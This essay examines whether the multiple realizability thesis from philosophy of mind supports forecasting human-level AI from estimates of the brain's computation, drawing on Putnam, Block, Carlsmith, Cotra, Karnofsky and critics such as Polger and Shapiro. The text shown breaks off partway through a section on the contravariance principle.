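# Does multiple realizability justify forecasting AI from estimates of the brain's computation?

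## Background: multiple realizability and brain-based forecasts

Multiple realizability is the thesis in philosophy of mind that physically different kinds of system can share one kind of mental state or perform one kind of mental function. The standard example is pain, which people and octopuses both seem to feel although their brains are built very differently. Brain-based forecasting is a method for predicting when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities. Forecasters estimate how much computation the human brain performs, treat the estimate as a guide to what a machine would need, and work out when that much computing will be affordable. The thesis bears on the method because forecasters apply an estimate from a system made of neurons to one made of silicon chips.

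### Putnam's argument

In the 1950s J. J. C. Smart and other philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes, in the way that water is H2O. On this view, the identity theory, each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state, so all creatures in pain, and only those, share a kind of brain state. The best-known reply is Hilary Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967). Putnam argued that an identity theorist would have to find a physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all enter, since octopuses are molluscs and, he thought, certainly feel pain. Creatures that cannot feel pain would have to be unable to enter that state. And if life elsewhere in the universe can feel pain, a law of nature would have to guarantee that it enters the same state.

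Putnam accepted that parallel evolution might conceivably produce the same physical basis for pain everywhere, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure. But he considered this an ambitious guess. The identity theory must also hold for every psychological state, not only pain, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. For example, the theory fails if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry but different physical states underlie their hunger. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists. An identity theorist could still define hunger as "either the mammal's state or the octopus's state", but Putnam dismissed this as an ad hoc rescue.

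The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that at least some mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds. The second is that a kind that is multiply realizable in this way cannot be identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. This conclusion doesn't establish how many sorts of system could have pain or hunger, or how difficult it would be to build one.

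A realizer is the physical system or mechanism that carries out a function in a given case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as an example: humans remember using the hippocampus, and bees using structures called mushroom bodies. If these are different kinds of mechanism, then memory is multiply realized, because more than one kind of realizer actually exists. A silicon implant that took over part of a person's memory would be another realizer, but so far only a possible one. The claim that memory is multiply realizable is weaker, because it requires only that different kinds of realizer could exist, whether or not any do.

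According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, metaphysicians have mostly discussed whether mental states could be realized in more than one way, since the mere possibility of a second realizer is enough to defeat an identity that is meant to hold necessarily. Philosophers who work closer to the brain sciences have looked for actual cases. Forecasters of human-level AI need multiple realization to be possible, because they are predicting a machine that nobody had built when they wrote. Actual cases matter to them as evidence of that possibility. They cannot simply appeal to the intuition that somebody could build a thinking machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* points out that this begs the question against the identity theorist, who denies that anything could think without the kinds of brain states that humans have.

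### Functionalism and the mousetrap

Putnam also proposed a rival theory, that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Functionalism, the general form of this idea, holds that a mental state's kind depends on its causes and effects, not on what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire for the state to end. The firing of certain nerve fibres might play this role in humans, and some state of the circuits might play it in an android.

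Putnam's version borrowed from the theory of computing. He described an organism by a "machine table", which lists every combination of internal state and sensory input, with the probability of each possible next state and movement. The table alone defines the states, so two systems with the same table are functionally alike, even if one runs on neurons and the other on something else. Putnam suggested that to feel pain, a system would need something like preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and damage sensors whose signals it strongly prefers not to receive.

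Philosophers often explain functionalism with a mousetrap. A mousetrap can be a spring and a bar, a sheet of glue or a dose of poison, provided it catches or kills mice. A diamond, by contrast, must be a carbon crystal with a particular structure, so cubic zirconia would not be diamond even if it were just as hard and clear. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists think that mental states are more like mousetraps than like diamonds. The mousetrap example appears in Jerry Fodor's essay *Explanations in Psychology*, not in his later 1972 paper with Ned Block, which is usually credited with it. Fodor remarks in a footnote that "mousetrap" can mean either a function or a mechanism, which is why people can talk of building a better one. His main example is the car engine, where "valve lifter" names a job and a camshaft is one thing that does it. Fodor held that, for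 any sequence of functionally defined states, the set of mechanisms able to produce it is indefinitely large.

*What Psychological States are Not* (Block and Fodor, 1972) lists three kinds of evidence for Putnam's claim. The first is the brain's flexibility. After an injury early in life, for example, the right hemisphere can take over language. The second is convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions by different physiological means. The third is that engineers could probably build a machine that resembled an organism psychologically but differed from it physically, which is close to what AI forecasters have in mind.

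In the same paper, Block and Fodor argue that the machine tables in Putnam's version of functionalism draw distinctions too finely. A machine table treats two states as different if they differ in any of their outputs. By this standard, if one person is most likely to say "damn" on stubbing a toe, and another "darn", the two are not in the same kind of pain. A functionalist therefore has to decide which differences count, and so at what level of detail to describe a system. Anyone estimating the brain's computation must similarly decide whether to describe the brain by its regions, neurons, branches of neurons or molecules.

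### Units of computation

Forecasters usually measure the size of a computation in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the speed of a computer in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives two reference points from the time. A V100, a chip then common in AI work, cost about $10,000 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

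Numbers in this field range so widely that people compare them by orders of magnitude, each one a factor of ten. Fugaku was between three and four orders of magnitude faster than the V100. Besides a high rate of computation, a computer needs enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts, or its processors will sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that these other resources are adequate, and warns that nobody can therefore tell from his figures which actual computers could match a brain.

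Forecast dates also depend heavily on the distinction between running compute, which a finished system uses when it works, and training compute, which its developers use to produce it. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so training involves running the system a very large number of times and adjusting it along the way. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites, used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude more.

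### Forecasts from Moravec to Cotra

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, began making brain-based forecasts in the 1970s, after finding that his laboratory's mainframe was much too slow for even simple machine vision. His advisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he got his first estimate of the brain's computation, about 10^12 operations per second, by comparing switching events in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In 1974 he compared this estimate with a chart showing the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the predicted date by five years.

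For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started again from the retina, which was comparatively well understood. He judged that a computer would need about 10^9 operations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, then scaled that figure up to the whole brain.

Later writers disagree about the result, some giving 10^13 operations per second and others 10^14. The 1988 figure was 10^13. Moravec says so in his recollections, and his essay *The Universal Robot* cites the 1988 book for "ten trillion" operations. The higher number comes from his later book *Robot*, where *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) puts the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. By then he was scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

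His dates barely changed. In 1988 he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the target by about 2020 or 2030, and in *Robot* he expected a $1,000 machine to reach the new one by about 2030. The second forecast required a hundred times more computation per dollar, but the price of computing had begun to fall faster than he had assumed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized this kind of forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and predicts that $1,000 will buy that much computation around 2023. In Edge's *The Singularity* he uses a figure twice as high, a trivial difference by the standards of the field. He also concedes there that people found it easier to believe in the hardware than in the software.

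That concession points to a gap in the early forecasts. A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program, which might take far longer to write than the computer takes to build. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed, took up the problem in 2020. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation, and Ajeya Cotra used his estimate in a report on "biological anchors", which are biological quantities used to estimate how much computation AI will need. Cotra's main change was to forecast when developers could afford to train a system as well as run one. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so its cost reflects at least some of the difficulty that the earlier forecasts left out.

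With that change, the recipe has three steps, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains for lay readers:

1. Estimate the brain's computation in FLOP/s, and from it the size of the AI system required. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough. Cotra assumed a system about ten times the size of the brain, in case artificial networks turn out to be less efficient.
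2. Work out what it would cost to train a system of that size. The answer depends on how many attempts the system needs in order to learn, and on how long each attempt lasts.
3. Find the year in which somebody could pay for it, by projecting the price of computing, improvements in software and the largest sum that a developer would spend.

In 2021, when Karnofsky was writing, training a system of this size on the hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date is when the falling cost meets the rising budget. Cotra's median was around 2050, but leading forecasts are now much earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

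Multiple realizability matters from the first step of Carlsmith's argument, which grants that a sufficiently powerful computer could, in principle, perform any cognitive task that the brain can. Someone who believed that only neurons could do the work of neurons would reject this. But Carlsmith also observes that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way, which we would also expect if many different mechanisms can serve the same function. A forecaster needs a machine to be able to do what the brain does, and the brain's computation to be informative about the machine's. Does multiple realizability, if true, support both of these claims or only the first, and how much of the forecast would fail if it were false?

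## The argument from realizability to a date, premise by premise

A forecaster who starts with the brain's computation and ends with a year has to make several assumptions on the way. Most forecasts leave some of them unstated, but together they form an argument with six premises:

1. A digital computer can do the tasks that the brain does.
2. Some level of detail captures everything in the brain that matters for those tasks, so a model at that level could do them too.
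3. Running a model at that level takes F FLOP/s.
4. AI that developers build by other means will also need about F, after an adjustment for how efficient it is compared with the brain.
5. The cost of training such a system follows from the cost of running it.
6. Computation is the limiting factor, so the system will appear at about the time that somebody can afford to train it.

Combined with a projection of computing prices and spending, the argument yields a date. Carlsmith assumes the first premise, though he notes that a few writers dispute it, and works on the second and third. Cotra's report supplies the rest of the argument.

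Multiple realizability makes the first premise more plausible but does not prove it. If octopuses and people can both be hungry, then hunger has two realizers. But both realizers are made of neurons, so the example doesn't show that a silicon chip could be a third. A forecaster needs the narrower claim that digital computers are among the systems that can do what the brain does.

The thesis also gives some support to the second premise. A description that fits two physically different systems must leave out the details on which they differ, and if both systems perform the function, those details can't be necessary to it. This doesn't show how much a modeller can leave out. The description that a human brain and an octopus brain share might be too coarse for anyone to write a program from it that does what either brain does.

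The other four premises concern quantities and the way AI research works, and multiple realizability doesn't support them. A spring and a sheet of glue can both catch mice, but you can't work out the price of glue from the price of springs. Someone could accept that silicon can do whatever neurons do and still not know whether F is 10^13 or 10^21, what training costs, or whether developers will run short of data before they run short of computation. The thesis even gives a slight reason to doubt premise 4, since mechanisms that differ physically may also differ in how much computation they use.

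### Outputs, processes and minds

Premise 1 could require a computer to produce the same outputs as the brain, to produce them by the same process, or to have a mind. Carlsmith requires only the same outputs. He defines performing a task as implementing a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another is to take at most a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*, and to do it as well as an average peer reviewer would. He leaves consciousness, moral status and personal identity out of the definition, insofar as they consist in something other than inputs and outputs, so a machine that matched the brain in his sense might not have them.

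This makes premise 1 much easier to defend than the claims philosophers usually discuss as multiple realizability, which concern states such as pain. A machine could review papers for *Nature* without feeling anything. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) separates the "practical" question of whether anybody could write a program that behaves like a person from the "metaphysical" question of whether the program would be conscious or understand anything. He suspects that many people who call AI metaphysically impossible really doubt only that anybody could build it. The philosopher John Searle is an exception, since he has made clear that if his best friend turned out to be controlled by a microchip, he would conclude that the friend had never been a person. Somebody with Searle's view can accept all six premises of the forecast.

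Requiring the same process is more demanding. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anything physically very unlike a brain could work the way a brain does. She thinks it confuses a process with its outputs to argue that problem solving must be multiply realizable because an answer is the same whether somebody speaks it or a screen displays it. A chess program can show its move on a screen, announce it aloud or push a piece across the board, and any of these will do because players can translate them all into a move. It doesn't follow that the process behind the move could run on different physical parts.

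Cao's distinction barely weakens premise 1 as Carlsmith states it, because he requires only the outputs. Her doubts also concern the whole collection of states and processes in a typical brain. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because these depend on far fewer of the brain's properties.

Premise 3, however, usually relies on the brain's process, because the most common way to estimate F is to count events inside the brain. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Carlsmith cites, estimates about 10^15 FLOP/s from about 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 connections each, firing about once a second. A forecaster who requires only the same outputs in premise 1 can't assume that the machine will take a similar number of steps to the brain. One who requires the same process has better grounds for using the brain's figure, but then has to answer Cao's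 argument.

### The lookup table

An extreme example shows how little we can infer from a system's outputs about the computing resources it uses. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block supposed that a very large team of programmers picks out and stores all the conversations in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences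 and types the fourth, and so on.

Block concluded that such a machine would converse sensibly but have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He meant this as an objection to behaviourism about intelligence, the view that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly. A forecaster who cares only about task performance needs to know how large the machine is, not whether it is intelligent. Block supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour-long test would use about a hundred of them. This gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

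This machine needs a huge amount of memory but little else. If the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree, as Block also suggests, finding the next reply takes hardly any arithmetic, so the machine could need far fewer FLOP/s than a brain. Carlsmith has to exclude such cases. He assumes adequate memory but not "unrealistically extreme abundance", and he gives a giant lookup table as an example of the latter.

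Block describes another machine with the opposite fault. It starts from the position, velocity and charge of every particle in somebody's body, and computes how the particles will move and therefore what the person will type. This machine stores no conversations, and it might need no more apparatus to run for a year than for an hour, but each second would take a vast amount of arithmetic. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, which Carlsmith summarises, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules in the brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s, against 10^15 for a model of populations of neurons. If all these machines worked, they could give equally good answers while using anything from almost no arithmetic to 10^43 FLOP/s.

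Aaronson places the example in the history of computer science. In the 1930s Alan Turing and others asked which problems a machine could solve at all. Almost every problem that people care about turned out to be solvable, so computer scientists began to ask how much time and memory a solution takes, and how that amount grows with the size of the problem, n. This is the subject of computational complexity theory. If the work grows in proportion to n², a problem twice as large takes four times the work. If it grows in proportion to 2^n, adding one to n doubles the work, and when n reaches 1,000 no computer could finish before the stars had burned out. Aaronson compares this to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

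He then applies this to conversation. Even if two people could exchange up to 10^20 bits before one concluded that the other was conscious, a table of every possible exchange would be finite, though too large for the observable universe. A computer could therefore in principle use it to pass the Turing test. Anyone who thinks that computers cannot pass must argue that every program that passes needs time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the lookup table's size does. In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim, and no hope of proving it with the mathematics of the time. Chatbots that hold long conversations on ordinary data-centre hardware have since made it hard to believe.

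Multiple realizability cannot settle that question, because the lookup table and a compact program would both realize the same conversational ability. The brain-compute estimate does address it. If a model of the brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s can do the brain's tasks, then human-level performance does not require astronomical resources, at least once somebody has the right program.

### Possible in principle and possible in practice

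Block's argument didn't require that anyone could build his lookup table, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. Shieber (2015), in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, argues that no memorizing machine that passes the Turing test can exist. Both may be right if Block means that the machine is conceivable and Shieber means that it could never exist. Block also suggested that the laws of nature might permit some version of the machine. The tapes could fit inside a human head if matter is infinitely divisible, or the table could be smaller if the judge used only the 850 words of Basic English.

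A forecast, however, requires a machine that is possible under the laws of nature and runs on hardware that somebody could build and pay for. Cao points out that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. Computers may be able to simulate anything in theory, but enough such inefficiencies could make some simulations physically impossible in the time and space available.

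The essay *Is the mind a program?* makes a similar distinction about consciousness. The "theoretical" version of the claim it examines is that an arbitrarily detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. The "practical" version is that a simulation could reproduce a brain's conscious experience on a computer that fits on the surface of the Earth and keeps up with real time. According to the essay, the practical version requires a level of description that meets three conditions:

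- It is simple enough for such a computer to run.
- It is causally closed, which means that the state of the model at one moment predicts its later states without any help from lower-level details.
- It contains enough information to fix what the person experiences.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because every detail a modeller adds to improve prediction increases the computation needed to run the model. The essay concludes that the brain probably has no level that meets all three conditions, partly because there was no selection pressure to keep the brain's software separate from its hardware.

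A forecaster can drop the condition about experience and relax the one about prediction. A model that reviews papers does not have to predict what a particular brain would have written, as long as its reviews are equally good. So a molecule that changes which neurons fire might be irrelevant to premise 2, if the altered firing makes the work no better or worse. The condition about simplicity remains essential. If nothing coarser than single molecules were adequate, premises 1 and 2 and multiple realizability would all still be true, but F would be 10^43 FLOP/s, 28 orders of magnitude above the figure that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. No forecast based on the price of computing could then give a useful date.

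### Counting the bricks in one bridge

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what a brain-compute estimate can establish. Suppose someone wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. They know of only one such bridge. If it is made of brick, they can count the bricks. If it is made of steel, they can try to estimate how many bricks would replace the steel. Either way, they might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough. They would not know the minimum number, because they have studied one bridge and not the theoretical limits of bridge-building.

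In the same way, the brain is one system that does the tasks, and a successful estimate shows that F FLOP/s is enough. The minimum could be much lower, though Carlsmith mentions one reason to think it isn't. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of the brain's resources. If so, no system could do those tasks with much less computation than the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate this suggestion.

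If the old bridge is made of steel, there is no obvious answer to the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to it. Carlsmith found that people often talk about the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain without saying what they mean, and he distinguishes four possibilities:

- **Any method:** the FLOP/s required to do the brain's tasks in any way at all.
- **Brain-like method:** the FLOP/s required to do them in a way that resembles the brain's.
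- **Findable method:** the FLOP/s required by a system that some specified process, such as a kind of training or engineering, could actually produce.
- **Other analogies with computers:** for example, the number of operations that the brain itself performs each second.

The figure for any method is the true minimum, and brain-based estimates can only give an upper bound on it. The figure for a brain-like method depends on how closely the method must resemble the brain. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the video game Donkey Kong. To reproduce how the chip runs the game, somebody could simulate every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall design. Each of these describes the chip correctly, but they require different numbers of operations. Simulating every transistor in a V100 would take many more FLOP/s than the V100 itself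 performs. Cao, whom Carlsmith consulted, told him that no single description of the brain's computations is privileged.

Counting the brain's own operations has the same problem, because the count depends on which events we treat as operations. Ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a neuron, open and close many more times each second than signals cross synapses. Even with a correct count, we would still need to know how many FLOP it takes to reproduce one of these events.

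The findable figure is the most useful for predicting a date. Carlsmith's favourite version of it is the number of FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do these tasks will use. But we can't get this number from neuroscience alone, because it depends on which research programmes and training methods turn out to work.

The argument for a date therefore shifts from a brain-like method, the usual subject of premise 3, to a method that developers can find, the subject of premise 4. Multiple realizability would connect the two if it meant that a computer will run the brain's own algorithm on different hardware, since the number of steps would then be roughly the same. But it can also mean that a computer does the same task with a different algorithm, which may take a very different number of steps. Developers who build AI "by other means" are using a different algorithm, so forecasters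 can't rely on multiple realizability to justify the efficiency adjustment.

### Whether a bound on computation is a bound on the date

The argument can support three conclusions, depending on how many of its premises are true. The weakest is that human-level AI is possible. This requires only premise 1, and it is the most that multiple realizability can support by itself. A stronger conclusion is that F is an upper bound, meaning that F FLOP/s is enough with the right software. This also requires premises 2 and 3. The strongest is that F is a point estimate, meaning that human-level AI will use roughly F FLOP/s, and this requires premise 4 as well.

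Carlsmith defends only a probabilistic upper bound. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the tasks, and he gives a probability of less than 10% that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. If the model leaves out something the tasks depend on, premise 2 is false and even this conclusion fails.

Karnofsky defends a similar reading of Cotra's report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He accepts most of the criticisms he had heard. He agrees that the method "acts as if" developers will train one enormous system by blind trial and error, and as if computation were the only major obstacle, and he thinks neither is likely. Developers also need researchers, experiments and, perhaps most importantly, a way to give a system a huge number of attempts at the task. He contrasts the method with climate models, which try to include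 every major influence on future temperature. Cotra's model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, so Karnofsky doesn't treat its output as the most likely date.

He uses it to decide which probabilities are reasonable. He forecasts "transformative" AI, which he expects when AI systems can automate enough scientific and technological progress.

| By the year | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
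|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Karnofsky bases his figure for 2060 on the expectation that developers will by then be able to afford almost the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They will also have had 40 years to improve their algorithms, collect data and deal with other obstacles. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived under those conditions. On most topics he would take that to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers it here because he thinks the claim carries a burden of proof. Cotra projects that by 2100 developers could afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed.

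Let H be the year in which F FLOP/s becomes affordable, and S the year in which somebody has software that can do the tasks with F FLOP/s. A system that uses F FLOP/s arrives in the later of these years. An upper bound on the computation required limits how late H can be, but not how late S can be. Carlsmith makes the same point about his own estimates. In 2020 he thought that enough FLOP/s were probably already available, but that the date of human-level AI was still "wide open". His estimates suggest that superintelligent aliens could write software that does the brain's tasks on existing computers, but this doesn't help much in predicting when humans will write it.

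The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson a case in which S might never come. An efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist, but finding it might take exponential resources. Humans could then have computers fast enough to run the program but never manage to write it.

To bound S as well, a forecaster needs a limit on the resources needed to find the software. To set that limit, *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a short restatement of Cotra's argument, assumes that computation will be the main bottleneck and that AI laboratories will not be much less efficient than nature at turning computation into intelligence.

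The essay's estimates depend heavily on what nature's total includes. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs about 10^24 FLOP. According to the discussion below the essay, training the language model GPT-3 took about half as much, and training Google's PaLM took about twice as much. Neither model could do everything a human brain can, so with the methods of the time, the computation a brain performs while a child grows up was not enough for a laboratory to produce human-level AI. A child starts with a genome that evolution has already found. If laboratories have to repeat some of evolution's search, the essay's estimates rise to between 10^31 and 10^43 FLOP. Those totals are better candidates for a bound on the date because they include the computation needed to find the design, but they limit the date only if laboratories can recreate the conditions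 for such a search and nothing else delays them.

So the late end of Karnofsky's range depends on his judgment that abundant computation and several decades of well-funded research would probably be enough to overcome the other obstacles. This judgment is reasonable, since developers would have strong incentives to overcome them, but it is about the progress of research. He could make it without accepting any particular view of how mental states relate to brains.

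The early end has a different weakness. An upper bound on computation can't show that AI won't come soon, just as knowing that 100,000 bricks are enough doesn't show that a builder with 10,000 will fail. Yet one of Karnofsky's reasons for not putting the probability of AI by 2036 above 50% is that, if AI has to learn from tasks that take a long time to attempt, developers probably won't have enough computation by then. This treats the estimate as close to a minimum, which requires premise 4. Cotra observed that by the time her route to AI becomes affordable, somebody may already have taken a cheaper one. Expectations have since shifted towards earlier dates, and Astral Codex Ten describes a debate in which most dates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

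## Objections to multiple realizability and what each does to the forecast

Most philosophers of mind still accept multiple realizability. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) write that the identity theory had very little support by the mid-1970s. They belong to a minority who think the consensus rests on weak evidence. Not all of the minority's objections weaken the forecast. For example, if there are only a few ways to build a mind, the brain may be a better guide to what a machine needs.

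### Comparing minds coarsely and brains finely

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple realizability revisited*, argued that multiple realization looks more common than it is because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. When philosophers say that people and octopuses both feel pain but have different brains, they ignore many differences between human and octopus pain while counting every difference in anatomy. People and octopuses may share both a mental state and a kind of brain state if we describe pain and brains coarsely, and may share neither if we describe both finely. Either way, each kind of mental state corresponds to one kind of brain state, as the identity theory requires.

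Bechtel and Mundale's evidence came from brain mapping. Neuroscientists divide the brain into areas partly by what each area does, and most of the brains they study are not human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bechtel and Mundale took the success of this work as a sign that different species process visual information with the same kinds of mechanism. Lawrence Shapiro, himself a critic of multiple realizability, objected that the brain areas in these studies are homologous, meaning the species inherited them from a common ancestor, so their similarity is no surprise. A better test would look for different brains that produce similar vision.

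Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett reply that vision research itself reveals "massive" multiple realization, from the proteins in neurons upwards, and that this doesn't trouble neuroscientists. Some of Aizawa's cases involve compensation, in which a change in one part of a mechanism offsets a change in another. One example, from the discussion below Polger and Shapiro's essay *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, is a reflex that keeps images steady on the retina when the head moves. As a child's head grows, the reflex has to adjust to keep doing this. Polger and Shapiro answer that nobody has thought variation of this sort prevents psychology from reducing to neuroscience, so they don't count it as multiple realization.

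In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf defends the mismatch itself. Horseshoe crabs, cats and primates all see Mach bands, illusory light or dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. The usual explanation is lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated receptor dampens its neighbours' signals and so exaggerates contrast. In the crab's eye, a tangle of almost randomly wired nerve fibres does this. In mammals, a separate class of cells does it, with precise connections and a different chemical messenger.

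A scientist can explain why an animal sees Mach bands just by saying that its eye uses lateral inhibition, but needs the details of that species' eye to explain exactly how the bands look. Bechtel and Mundale object to combining one coarse description of a function with fine descriptions of several mechanisms, but a scientist needs both to work out which mechanisms could produce lateral inhibition. Weiskopf concedes that lateral inhibition may not cause Mach bands. Even then, the crab and the mammal would perform the same inhibition by different means.

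Bechtel and Mundale limited their claim to "organic life forms", and it is difficult to extend to machines. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, point out that an artificial neural network shares no anatomy with a brain. To say that the network has the same "brain area" as a person, we would have to define brain areas purely by what they do. But then brain areas would themselves be multiply realizable, and the identity theorist could keep the identity claim only by accepting multiple realizability.

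McGrath and Russin also reject Bechtel and Mundale's assumption that neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology if mental states were multiply realized. People can play chess with coconuts in the sand, but someone trying to learn the rules by watching a game on an ordinary board would still get a useful clue from the matching pieces in the front row. Similarly, a forecaster can accept multiple realizability and still study the brain to find out what a task involves.

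So even if Bechtel and Mundale are right about animals, that doesn't undermine premise 1, that a computer can do the brain's tasks. Their advice to match levels of detail matters more for premises 2 and 3, about which model of the brain is adequate and how much computation it takes to run. Carlsmith describes his tasks coarsely, so it is reasonable to hope that a coarse model will do. Anyone who insisted on a molecular model for the same tasks could overestimate F, the computation required, by many orders of magnitude. But we still need neuroscience to find out which details the model can omit.

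### If there are few ways to build a mind

In his 2004 book *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro contrasted multiple realization with the mental constraint thesis, which says there are strong constraints on what can realize a mind. He argued that humanlike cognition needs, among other things, sense organs with receptors packed at varying densities, maps of those organs in the brain, and a broadly modular brain. He and Weiskopf drew opposite conclusions about lateral inhibition. Shapiro thought that if it turns up in many species, there may be very few ways to build a visual system out of living tissue.

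Polger and Shapiro later set a strict test for multiple realization. Two things pass only if they meet all of these conditions:

- One science puts them in the same kind.
- Another science puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second science are among those that enable them to count as the same in the first.
- The difference is more than ordinary variation within a kind.

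A clockwork watch and a digital watch count as multiple realization because they keep time with different sorts of mechanism. Two crows' wings with different numbers of feathers don't count, and neither do two clockwork watches when a small difference in the length of their springs makes one run fast and the other slow. Polger and Shapiro argue that many well-known examples from psychology don't count either, because the mental abilities differ or the brains don't differ enough.

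Polger and Shapiro also criticise a common shortcut to premise 1, the argument that thinking is computation, that the same program can run on different hardware, and that thinking therefore can too. They reply that computers can be called abstract in two senses. A Turing machine, with its infinite memory, is a mathematical object, and a great many physical systems could correspond to it. A physical computer is abstract only in the sense that our description of it omits details. Physicists also omit details when they describe a ball rolling down a slope, but nobody infers from this that rolling is multiply realizable. Some physical computing systems might therefore work with only a few kinds of parts, and we need evidence to find out whether the brain is one of them.

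Polger and Shapiro argue in *Evidence and Modality* that claims about possibility need evidence too. This challenges a forecaster who answers that a machine only has to be possible. If there were no good evidence of actual multiple realization, it would be harder to show that it was possible.

Weiskopf replies to Shapiro that most of these constraints are on organisation rather than materials. Engineers have built silicon retinas that perform lateral inhibition with integrated circuits and no neurotransmitters. So even if every good visual system needs lateral inhibition, many different mechanisms may be able to provide it.

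Constraints of this kind would help the forecaster by supporting premise 4, that AI built by other means will need about F. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, if every bridge across the river had to have nearly the same design, the number of bricks in one would be a good estimate for the next. Likewise, if anything that does the brain's tasks has to be organised much as the brain is, an AI system may need a similar amount of computation. Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina already depends on a constraint like this.

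Recent mathematical work gives the idea some support. Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins proposed a "contravariance principle", which says that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and so the more alike the solutions will be. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this principle for two artificial neural networks with similar layered designs. They call corresponding layers weakly aligned if a linear formula converts the activity of one into the activity of the other, and strongly aligned if the individual units also match one to one, apart from a change of scale.

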